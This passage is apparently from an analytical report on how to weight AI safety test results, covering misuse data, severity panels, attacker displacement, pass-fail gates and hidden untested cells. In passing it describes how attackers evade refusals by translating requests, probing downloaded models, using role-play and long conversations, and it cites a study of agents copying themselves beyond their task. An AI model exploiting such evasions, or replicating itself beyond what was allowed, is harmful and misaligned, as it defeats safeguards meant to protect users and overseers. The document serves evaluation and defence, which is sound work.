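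Misuse of a stolen AI service key would at first look like the owner's own activity in a usage log. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Even a complete record would not settle what counts as one attempt. One member of the same collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys. Another broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The first case could count as one attempt or 1.8 million, and the second as one or 200. As with traffic, the tester has to choose a unit and measure severity for that same unit.

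Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. It says safeguards greatly reduce what these models will do for a cyberattacker. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers may also have found the older models sufficient, or escaped detection. The absence of recorded attempts therefore doesn't justify setting a to zero when testing a new model.

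### Incident databases and expert estimates

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather accounts of harm from AI systems, largely from news coverage. They include cases that companies have not disclosed, and they cover more than one company's models. However, they record an incident only if harm happened, somebody connected it to AI, and somebody wrote about it. The count therefore depends on the number of attempts times the failure rate (a·f), the chance of harm, and the chance of publicity. A cell with 1,000 attempts and a failure rate of 1% produces ten failures, the same as a cell with 20 attempts and a failure rate of 50%. A tester who used incidents to measure attempts would give the two cells equal weight, even though people attack the first fifty times as often.

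Where records are scarce, the alternative is to ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The first two give *a*, the total number of attempts per year. The third is the probability that the whole attack succeeds against its target, which is different from the probability that a language model fails to refuse.

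The team first estimated each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence and past cases. They then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, says this stage relies on expert judgement because historical data are scarce. For one of the nine risk models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts.

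The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But calculating a misuse weight requires the number of attempts, so the disagreement is still a problem. It also grew as the hacking tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often lower.

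Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present, but their less precise finding that AI added to all four quantities, with no single one dominating, is still useful to testers. It suggests that better models may attract more attempts as well as make each attempt more dangerous, so a count of attempts from last year can be too low even if it was complete. The method is also new, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, identified only a few publications as its foundation.

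Unlike logs and incident databases, an expert model can assign a likelihood to an attack that has never happened. However, nobody can check that likelihood for a long time.

### Why the number of published attacks is a poor guide

A tester short of data might count the research papers or known techniques in each cell and use the count to estimate how likely attacks are. The audit by Iyer and colleagues showed how far this can raise a coverage figure. The count is a poor estimate because researchers need results that are new and easy to measure, preferably on a benchmark that other people already use, while attackers need a technique that works and takes few resources. An attacker has no reason to publish that technique or to stop using it when it becomes old.

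A count of published techniques also doesn't measure how much each one is used. Anthropic reports that a way of running autonomous attacks, which it documented in November 2025 in a suspected state-sponsored campaign, has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It adds that free tools such as PentAGI, a framework for running hacking agents, give much of the same machinery to anyone who downloads them. A count of techniques would include such a tool once, but would include a hundred variations on a method of disguising a request as a hundred entries, even if nobody outside a laboratory had ever tried them.

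Publication can even reduce the danger if developers read the paper and fix the weakness. The count is better evidence about f than about a, because a published technique has worked on some model. Published techniques are therefore a good source of prompts for a cell, whatever the cell's weight.

### When attackers move

All these sources describe past attempts. A tester who takes weights from them assumes that attackers will keep choosing the same cells after the developer acts on the results. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts, 10 in cell X and 90 in cell Y. Each failure does 10 units of harm in X and 2 units in Y. The model fails half the time in both cells, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.5 × 10 = 50 units in X and 90 × 0.5 × 2 = 90 units in Y, or 140 in total.

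Misuse was more likely in Y in the past, so the developer puts all its effort there. This brings Y's failure rate down to 5% and its harm down to 90 × 0.05 × 2 = 9. With the harm in X unchanged at 50, the forecast total is 59. But if all the attackers in Y respond by moving to X, the total harm is 100 × 0.5 × 10 = 500, more than three times what it was before the repair.

That extreme case seems unlikely. Before the repair, the model failed equally often in both cells, and a failure in X did five times as much harm, so anyone who wanted to do as much harm as possible would already have been in X. The 90 people in Y presumably wanted something that X does not offer, such as money. For example, a romance scammer whose scripts stop working would have little use for instructions on making a pathogen.

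However, the forecast would be wrong even if far fewer attackers moved. Each attacker who moves from Y to X adds 4.9 units of expected harm, so the total exceeds the original 140 once 17 of the 90 have moved.

How many attackers would move depends on how the cells differ. If X and Y are different harms, most attackers will probably stay where they are. If they are the same harm in two languages, or by two attack techniques, an attacker can move with little effort and still pursue the same aim. For example, a fraudster refused in English can paste the request into a translator. Past likelihood is therefore a more reliable basis for weighting a taxonomy's harm categories than its languages and attack types.

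Anthropic's cases include fixed aims and flexible ones. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, but whenever a security product detected its malware, its agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were less selective and looked for whatever was exposed.

Economists and security researchers have studied the same problem with physical targets. *Choosing What to Protect*, a draft posted online in 2023, models an attacker who can see how a defender has distributed its resources and a defender who does not know what the attacker prefers. More protection at one location makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender's best plan sometimes leaves a location undefended. It also sometimes leaves a location more vulnerable than necessary, even when extra protection would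 cost nothing, because this influences where the attacker strikes.

Airport security is an imperfect comparison for language models. A guard at one airport cannot protect another, whereas training a model to refuse fraud in one language may improve its refusals in others. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, which reduces the misuse the developer measures but may not reduce misuse overall.

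### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies adopted a formula for terrorism risk with the same three parts as H = a·f·h. It multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds), and consequence (the damage from a successful attack). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations between them, and that agencies cannot use its scores to work out how best to divide a defensive budget.

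Suppose a model fails half the time in one language and never in another. A tester who uses the average failure rate of 25% expects 25 failures from 100 attempts. If attackers have learned which language works and make 90 of their attempts in it, the expected number is 45. Multiplying a and f within each cell accounts for this correlation between attempts and failures, but only if the cells are narrow enough that attackers cannot pick out the weak spots inside them.

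*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a forecast. If attackers know which targets the defender considers most likely and avoid them, the forecast becomes wrong.

Keeping the forecast secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. On these figures an attacker would choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

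Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. It will 60% of the time, and the attacker then uses it. The other 40% of the time, the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The advantage of light protection is modest and disappears if the attacker can learn little in advance, but the defender cannot choose correctly without knowing what the attacker can learn.

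An attacker can easily learn which versions of a request a language model refuses by trying many of them and seeing each result immediately. Bans and monitoring make this harder, but an attacker can practise on a downloaded model, where neither applies.

Another of their invented examples is a warning against estimating vulnerability from records of real attacks.

| Success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
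|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack within each group, but A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the totals because nearly all the skilled attackers chose it. A developer's logs could be misleading in the same way. If mostly beginners attack a cell, it will show a low failure rate, which may reflect their inexperience more than the model's robustness. This is another reason to measure f with a test suite that uses prompts of known difficulty.

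Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula as a useful first indicator in a 2010 article with colleagues, replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can rank risks wrongly, not how often it does so in practice. Brown and Cox put the burden of proof on the formula's defenders, who in their view have never shown that it beats random choice.

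In an evaluation of a system for forecasting political crises, simple models that mostly predicted the recent past would continue came close to the target of 80% accuracy, but their design meant they missed every new outbreak of conflict. A misuse forecast based on last year's bans could likewise be accurate on average but give no warning of a new kind of attack.

*Danger Zone*, a later review of terrorism risk methods, replies that the criticism assumes attackers know the defender's probabilities and that, taken to its conclusion, it would forbid calculating any probabilities. Analysts who use words such as "high" and "low" instead are still relying on prior beliefs, so the review recommends stating those beliefs as numbers and revising them as evidence arrives. That is sound advice, but it does not answer the example with attacks A and B, where the attacker never sees the defender's estimates.

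Cox prefers instead to model the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis. *Danger Zone* lists working uses of such models, including assigning air marshals to flights and planning patrols at Los Angeles airport. It also points out that these models usually assume attackers are rational and have complete information, which is true of few real attackers.

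Brown and Cox recommend a less demanding approach when the defender cannot know the probabilities. The defender lists the attack patterns consistent with what it knows and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. In the two-cell case, assume that the same effort spent on X would also cut its failure rate to 5%.

| Where the effort goes | Nobody moves | Everyone moves to the other cell |
|---|---|---|
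| Y | 59 | 500 |
| X | 95 | 100 |

Effort on X limits the worst result to 100 units of harm, but leads to 36 more units than effort on Y if nobody moves. It is also the better choice if only nine of the 90 attackers in Y would move to X, because effort on Y then leads to 103 units of harm, more than effort on X does in either column. The developer therefore needs to judge whether one in ten of these attackers would switch cells, which is far easier than predicting how many attacks each cell will receive next year.

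## Who sets the weights

People often set weights without choosing numbers for them. For example, a benchmark team that orders 1,000 prompts for every kind of harm gives each kind equal weight, and a developer whose rules leave out a kind of harm has probably given it a weight of zero.

### Developers

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and other rules specify what the models should refuse. Graders apply these rules, so a reply that the rules permit does not count as a failure, even if it causes harm. Testers therefore have little reason to create a cell for such replies. Outsiders can usually read the usage policy but rarely the evidence behind it.

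The developer also decides which traffic to count and which categories to publish. OpenAI left business customers, the API and conversations with attached files out of its deployment simulation, so a tester who based weights on that sample would give those uses a weight of zero. OpenAI also chose the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulation, some of which came from an automated search of real replies. That is better evidence than most outsiders have, but readers cannot tell which categories the company considered and dropped.

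### Benchmark makers

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, which include child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and breaches of intellectual property. Half of the prompts represent users who ask for harmful material outright, and the other half represent users who know enough to add a misleading excuse.

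The overall score is the percentage of all responses that are unsafe, which is F = Σ w·f with a weight of one twelfth for every hazard. Two chatbots that each give 120 unsafe responses both score 1%, even if one gave them all to defamation prompts and the other to weapons prompts. The second chatbot would have failed on 12% of the weapons prompts, and its separate grade for that hazard would show this. But MLCommons designed the overall grade for non-technical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, and they may not read the separate grades.

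Ghosh and colleagues define risk by probability and severity, and say that their taxonomy is not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. They do not claim that the twelve hazards are equally dangerous. Equal numbers of prompts make sense for measuring each hazard with similar precision, but pooling the results gives every hazard the same weight, which treats them as equally important.

Because hazards are weighted equally, the weight of any particular harm also depends on where MLCommons drew the category boundaries. Defamation is its own category, so it gets 8.3% of the total weight. "Nonviolent crimes" is also one category, but it includes threats, fraud, arson, drug production, illegal gun-making and hacking. If its prompts are divided evenly among the six groups of crimes in the definition, financial crimes such as fraud get 1.4%. Users of the standard may also drop sexual content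 and specialised advice where they are irrelevant, and dropping both raises the weight of each remaining hazard to 10%.

Definitions can set a weight to zero inside a category. A response with medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is correct. Expert attackers also have zero weight, because the test includes no prompts from them. This omission probably matters, because in a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation.

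An MLCommons working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The paper's contributors include employees of Google, Meta and Cohere, all of which build language models. Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period as a limitation. The working group's choices now extend well beyond the first English version. MLCommons has a separate official set of 12,000 prompts for each language, and its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested across the AILuminate family of benchmarks.

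*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) objects to pooling different kinds of risk and proposes weighting the failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use. In its example, models refuse prompts about self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence at broadly similar rates, which the paper attributes to the benchmark's design. Weights based on prevalence would give a better estimate of how often users encounter each failure. However, whoever estimates the prevalence would then be setting the weights, and the weights would ignore severity.

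Some academic teams include severity in the score. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, rates each question from 1 to 5 for severity. It rates each answer from 1 to 4 for how easily someone could carry it out and from 1 to 4 for how much new risk it adds. The score is the severity multiplied by the sum of the other two ratings and divided by 8, or zero if the model refuses. Excluding refusals, the least harmful answer to a level-5 question scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, while the most harmful answer to a level-2 question scores 2. By choosing a scale of 1 to 5, the designers made the most dangerous questions count five times as much as the mildest.

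In other benchmarks, language models supply the severities. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, had GPT-4o rate the harm in two versions of each request from 0 to 10 and applied those ratings to other versions with the same intent. For *CAPSafe*, the researchers averaged the ratings of two models and chose the cut-off points between low, moderate, high and severe. This method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but a model cannot be held responsible for a weight, so the researchers still have to defend the numbers.

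### Legislators

Legislators influence weights mainly by naming risks. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Software testers multiply these two quantities to get risk exposure, but the Act has no formula for combining them and no scale for either. It bans some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk, which gives testers a rough ranking of uses but not how much more weight one should get than another.

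The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about the most capable models. Signing it is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

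They must also look for other systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. They estimate the probability and severity of harm for each one and may express the result as a label, a position in a risk matrix or a number. They also define the tiers they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

The four named risks are a judgement negotiated among people with many different interests, since hundreds of organisations and individuals commented on the drafts. In the five-cell example, only the biological weapons cell clearly falls under them. If a tester weighted only that cell, suite A's coverage would be 0% and suite B's 100%. The duty to look for other risks might bring in self-harm, but the developer would be the first to judge whether it qualifies and how much it counts. The Code therefore limits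 what a developer can leave out, but it does not set any of the weights.

### Panels and affected users

*GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark for conversations between chatbots and elderly people, took its weights from a panel. The method has three steps.

1. Sixty people recruited through Prolific, an online service for research participants, rated the harm of each type of risk from 1 (slightly harmful) to 7 (extremely harmful).
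2. The researchers averaged the ratings for each type and divided the average by the sum of all the averages to get its weight.
3. They set a target number of prompts for each type in proportion to its weight, and came as close to the targets as they could after discarding unsuitable prompts.

A failure rate pooled over these prompts is automatically weighted by severity. The method is simple and easy to check, and its weights come from more people than most research teams have. But the scale compresses differences in severity. Self-harm and suicide had the highest average, 6.64, and no average can be below 1, so the largest weight is at most 6.64 times the smallest. In the five-cell example, the largest severity is 100,000 times the smallest.

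A panel can estimate larger ratios by comparing failures directly. In a hypothetical interview for the five-cell example, a rater says that one fraud failure is as bad as 10 harassment failures, one self-harm failure is as bad as 10 fraud failures, and one biological weapons failure is as bad as 1,000 self-harm failures. Multiplying these answers gives the example's severities of 1, 10, 100 and 100,000. The interviewer can then check the rater's consistency by asking how many harassment failures are as bad as one self-harm failure. The answer should be 100.

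However, multiplying the answers also multiplies their errors. If each of the three answers is twice as high as it should be, the correct severities are 1, 5, 25 and 12,500, and suite A has the higher coverage, at 72.5% to 68.8%. Some raters will also refuse to say how many insults are as bad as one death. Their refusal is useful information about the weights, which a panel loses if it forces them to give a number.

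The choice of panel matters as much as the questions. In the disability study by Kim and colleagues, raters judged harms close to their own disability as more severe, so leaving out a group would probably lower the weight of the harms that affect it. Affected people can also contribute to a suite without influencing its weights. For a pilot study connected with AILuminate, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers on Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. They could make the prompts more realistic, but not change the hazards' relative weights, because each hazard still had 1,000 prompts.

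### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer that publishes risk-weighted coverage holds the traffic data, chooses the weights and benefits from a high score. A company that had run suite A could truthfully report coverage of 99% if it weighted by traffic, or 51.6% if it weighted by traffic times severity. If it set the severity of biological weapons to 10,000, it could report 85.5%. All three figures describe the same tests, and an outsider who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the others were possible.

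Outsiders have interests too, as Palo Alto Networks did when its researchers audited the public attack benchmarks. Having an outsider choose the weights may therefore replace one conflict of interest with another.

Developers can reply, with some justification, that outsiders lack the data to choose sensible weights and that publishing the data would violate users' privacy. Ghosh and colleagues, who have no chat service to defend in the paper, say that privacy requirements and the nature of the prompts make it almost impossible to use recordings of real users. But the reply applies only to traffic and records of misuse. Logs don't show how severe a failure would be, so access to them gives a developer no special authority to judge how bad a biological weapons failure would be compared with an insult.

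Without the logs, external evaluators can still measure failure rates with their own prompts and publish the results for each cell, which requires no weights. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and the details of its automatic grader secret so that developers cannot tune a model to them. Evaluators can also take rough traffic shares from a public sample such as WildChat, although these are unreliable for rare cells.

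Evaluators can narrow what they need to ask the developer. Suppose an evaluator accepts the severities in the five-cell example and has good estimates of every traffic share except the one for biological weapons. Suite B has the higher coverage if more than about 17 messages in a million fall in that cell, and suite A does if fewer do. The developer can say whether its figure is above or below 17 without revealing the figure or any conversation. The evaluator could also send the developer a list of severities and ask for the resulting coverage, so that the party holding the data would not also choose the weights.

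Both requests depend on the developer answering truthfully, so they work best if an auditor can inspect the logs under a confidentiality agreement. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator can be found. This requirement gives outsiders access to the model, but not necessarily to its traffic.

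If a developer publishes its risk weights before it runs the tests, it cannot pick weights that favour the cells it happened to finish. It could still choose weights that favour cells it already plans to test, so the weights also need reasons that others can dispute.

### Publishing the weights and the disagreement

Publishing the weights lets readers check whether a good result on one item could hide a bad result on another. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* gives a worked example from an imaginary clinic that assesses patients before surgery. A language model compares an anaesthetist's list of risks with a specialist's and gives a score out of 100. Noticing the critical items counts for 30% of the score, and four other qualities make up the rest.

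If the anaesthetist misses one critical item, the subscore for critical items is at most 0.4. With full marks for everything else, the total would still be 82, which falls in the "medium" band. The designers therefore added a rule that a major omission limits the total to 69 and sends the case to a human. Weights alone would have been less clear, because high scores on other qualities could always offset some of the loss. According to the paper, the rule fails if the anaesthetist and the specialist both miss the same risk.

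Two other papers show how weights can be published. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), which grades answers to business support questions, lists its eight weights and says they reflect an organisation's tolerance for risk. Invented facts have the largest weight, 0.20, and several other faults have 0.10. When the paper recalculates the scores with equal weights and with more weight on finding the right documents, the ranking of systems on long questions does not change, and the scores typically move by less than 3%. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on the security of code written by models, reports a score weighted by severity and scenario next to one in which every weight is 1, so readers can see how much the weights affect the score.

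Averaging the weights that different people choose can hide disagreement among them. Suppose three experts put the severity of a biological weapons failure at 10,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Under the first two estimates, suite A has the higher coverage. The average, 40,000, puts suite B ahead by 83.8% to 70.1%, while the median, 10,000, puts suite A ahead. A report that gave only the average would present one expert's conclusion as the panel's.

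Showing the scores over the whole range of estimates is more informative. The table does this for the five-cell example and adds a fourth, higher value.

| Severity of biological weapons | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85.5% | 80.3% |
| 17,100 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.6% | 88.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.4% | 97.6% |

Suite B's coverage stays between 80% and 98%, while suite A's ranges from 10% to 86%. Someone who wants to avoid a very low score can therefore choose suite B without settling on a severity. The rows still need to stay together, because reporting only the two ranges would suggest that they overlap by chance and hide the fact that the disputed severity determines which suite is ahead.

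### Rerunning a result under other weights

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents that manage an online service make more copies of themselves than their task requires. Their risk score combines how often an agent makes too many copies with how many copies it makes in total. Each measure normally has a weight of 0.5. To check this choice, the team recalculated the scores of five models in two situations, raising the weight on the number of copies to 0.6 and then 0.7. The high-risk and low-risk models remained so, and the order of the five models was the same under all three weightings. The largest change in a score was from 0.70 to 0.82.

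The check was narrow because it varied the weight on the number of copies only between 0.5 and 0.7. It also left out 16 of the study's 21 models, at least one of which would have changed rank. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of ten trials in the first situation, but it made 38 copies in total, as many as some of the riskiest models. By the study's formula, its score would rise from 0.55 with equal weights to 0.73 with a weight of 0.7 on the number of copies. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on would rise only from 0.59 to 0.68, so GPT-4o would overtake it. The broad classes may well be robust, but the ranking is less robust than the check of five models suggests.

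In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran a comparison of methods on AI agents under 1,000 random reweightings, multiplying each original weight by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The same method came first in 96–100% of them. The range of the factors matters more than the number of reweightings.

The five-cell example would pass the same check, even though its order reverses when the severity of biological weapons drops to 10,000. The cells that only suite A tests have a combined weight of 2.70, and those that only suite B tests have 10.99. In the draw most favourable to suite A, the first total doubles to 5.40 and the second halves to 5.495, so suite B would come first in all 1,000 draws. A tester might then report that the result does not depend on the weights.

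The check misses the reversal because it lets each weight fall by at most half, while the experts in the example disagree about one severity by a factor of ten. If the tester draws that severity log-uniformly between 10,000 and 1,000,000, suite A ranks first in about 12% of draws. A sensitivity check should therefore vary each weight by as much as informed people disagree about it. A factor of two may be more than enough for traffic shares from a large log, but it is far too small for the severity of a catastrophe that has never happened.

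## How a high weighted score can conceal an untested region

A weighted score can stay high under a wide range of weights even when a dangerous cell has no tests. In the five-cell example, suite A doesn't test the biological weapons cell or the cell for self-harm in a low-resource language, yet its coverage is at least 90% for any biological weapons severity up to 3,100.

### Compensation between cells

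At a severity of 3,100, the weights add up to 13.00, and suite A's three cells contribute 11.70, or 90%. Leaving out the biological weapons cell lowers suite A's score by 2.4 percentage points, and leaving out the low-resource language lowers it by another 7.6. Covering long English conversations about self-harm adds 69 points, which more than offsets both omissions.

Any weighted score can conceal an untested region. A score of 90% means the untested cells together hold 10% of the weight, and in a taxonomy of a thousand cells that could be one cell or nine hundred. The score also doesn't limit how severe a single failure in those cells could be. One biological weapons failure with a severity of 3,100 does as much harm as 31 self-harm failures with a severity of 100.

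The most direct remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing in every cell, like the minimum that Amland's customer accepted for every function of the banking system. A tester might require 30 graded responses per cell and publish no total until every cell has them. Under this rule, Suite A would have no score at any severity.

Floors require more responses as the taxonomy grows. Twelve harms, 60 languages, three conversation lengths and four attack types make 8,640 cells. A floor of 30 responses per cell takes 259,200 responses, before any extra testing where the risk is highest. By comparison, the official AILuminate test has 12,000 prompts.

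With a low floor, tests may also miss failures in the cells they cover. Neuwinger and colleagues made several prompts from each template by filling the same gap with different words. Templates that failed with only some of these fillings produced 60–100% of all unsafe answers, and testing one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could fail. A floor therefore needs to specify both how many requests to test and how many versions of each.

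A tester can also report the coverage of the least-tested severe cell next to the total. The table shows both for the five-cell example, counting a cell as severe if its severity is 100 or more.

| Suite | Weighted coverage | Least-tested severe cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51.6% | 0% |
| A, with biological weapons at 3,100 | 90.0% | 0% |
| B | 88.1% | 100% |
| B, with half the biological weapons tests done | 66.1% | 50% |

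The second column takes no extra work to produce, and revising a cell's severity does not change it as long as the cell stays above the severity threshold. But someone has to choose that threshold, and the figure does not show partial progress. With a hundred severe cells, a suite that has tested 99 of them and one that has tested none both score 0%, so the report should also give the number of severe cells still untested.

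Reporting the worst failure rate is less straightforward, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 100 cells all have a true failure rate of 2% and a tester grades 50 responses in each, there is about an 83% chance that at least one cell will show a rate of 8% or more. Retesting the worst cell with new prompts corrects this error but leaves fewer prompts for the other cells.

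### Gates for catastrophic harms

Another remedy is to take catastrophic harms out of the total and give each one a separate pass-or-fail test, or gate. Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle the gravest risks from their most capable models, already work in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a model's capability in a dangerous field as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model with High capability, and must also have safeguards during development if the model reaches Critical capability.

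These rules contain no weights, so good results on harassment cannot offset a dangerous result on weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said this had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training. An average over all kinds of harm would not have added that urgency if the model's other results had been good.

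A capability threshold concerns what a model could do and whether its safeguards are adequate, whereas coverage measures what testers have examined. A tester can apply a gate to a test suite by reporting each catastrophic cell as passed, failed or untested. Suite A's biological weapons result would be "untested", regardless of the severity assigned to it. With that cell excluded, suite A has the higher coverage, 92.2% to 78.7%, so a report has to show the gate results and the total together.

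Gates are hard to apply when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the latest version of a framework that began with fixed capability levels, which Anthropic says proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer gave much reassurance. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That is sensible when there is doubt, but it means that a model may face stricter safeguards even if it is not dangerous.

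The company that sets a gate can usually change it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Revisions can be improvements, but a "pass" is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the rule the model passed.

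A gate also protects only against the harms it covers. OpenAI, for example, handles persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In the five-cell example, a gate for biological weapons would not increase testing in the low-resource language.

### Rare cells merged with common ones

Floors and gates both apply to cells, so neither protects a rare situation that shares a cell with a common one. Suppose, again using invented rates, the assistant in the five-cell example fails in 1% of long English conversations about self-harm and in 40% of self-harm conversations in the low-resource language. If a tester merges the two cells and samples them by traffic, about one prompt in ten will be in the low-resource language, and the measured failure rate will be about 4.9%. If all the prompts are in English, as in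 suite A, it will be about 1%. Both suites would satisfy a floor for the merged cell, but a reader couldn't tell from either figure that one group of users gets a harmful response in 40% of these conversations.

Ford and colleagues found that combining results from two widely spoken languages can conceal which model is the least safe. They gave four models the same 363 attacks in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images, and counted an attack as successful if a rater judged the response even mildly harmful. The table averages the results with and without images.

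| Model | English | Mexican Spanish | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.2% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.3% |

Pixtral Large is the most vulnerable model when the English and Spanish results are combined, but a company choosing a model for Mexican users has more reason to worry about Qwen Omni, which is the more vulnerable of the two in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, so the raters could account for part of the overall difference between English and Spanish. But a Spanish panel that was more lenient in general would not by itself explain why the order of the two models reversed.

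The effect of language also depended on the type of attack. Role-play attacks worked much less well in Spanish, while visually explicit ones worked better. Reporting results separately by language and by attack type would hide this pattern, because it appears only in combinations of the two.

Two groups of prompts can have the same failure rate but fail on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording of a translated prompt fixed and changed only the names in it. Local and generic names made the models fail about equally often, but of the harmful requests that succeeded with at least one version, fewer than half succeeded with both. A cell that contains only generic names would have the right failure rate and still miss many of the failures that a local user could cause.

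Conversation length raises the same problem with higher stakes. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gives no failure rates, so the statement doesn't show how common the problem is. If a taxonomy has one cell for suicide and a suite fills it with opening messages, the suite gets credit for the whole cell even though it tests only the start of conversations, where the safeguards work best.

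In October 2025, OpenAI said that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The Decoder reported that acceptable responses on suicide had risen from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. These are the company's own measurements, and "longer" is a broad cell, so the overall rate could include much worse results in the longest conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes in May 2026, meant to help the model notice risk that emerges over time.

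Test designers can fix this by splitting cells where they have reason to suspect that the model behaves differently, even if the new cells have little traffic. This evidence makes language and conversation length good candidates for splitting. The topic of an insult may be easier to label, but there is no comparable reason to expect it to affect the model's behavior.

Each split leaves fewer prompts per cell. With 1,200 prompts, twelve cells can have 100 each. Splitting every cell by five languages and three conversation lengths gives 180 cells with six or seven prompts each. A model that fails on 5% of prompts has about a 70% chance of producing no failures in seven. The tester must then add prompts or accept that most cells will be uninformative.

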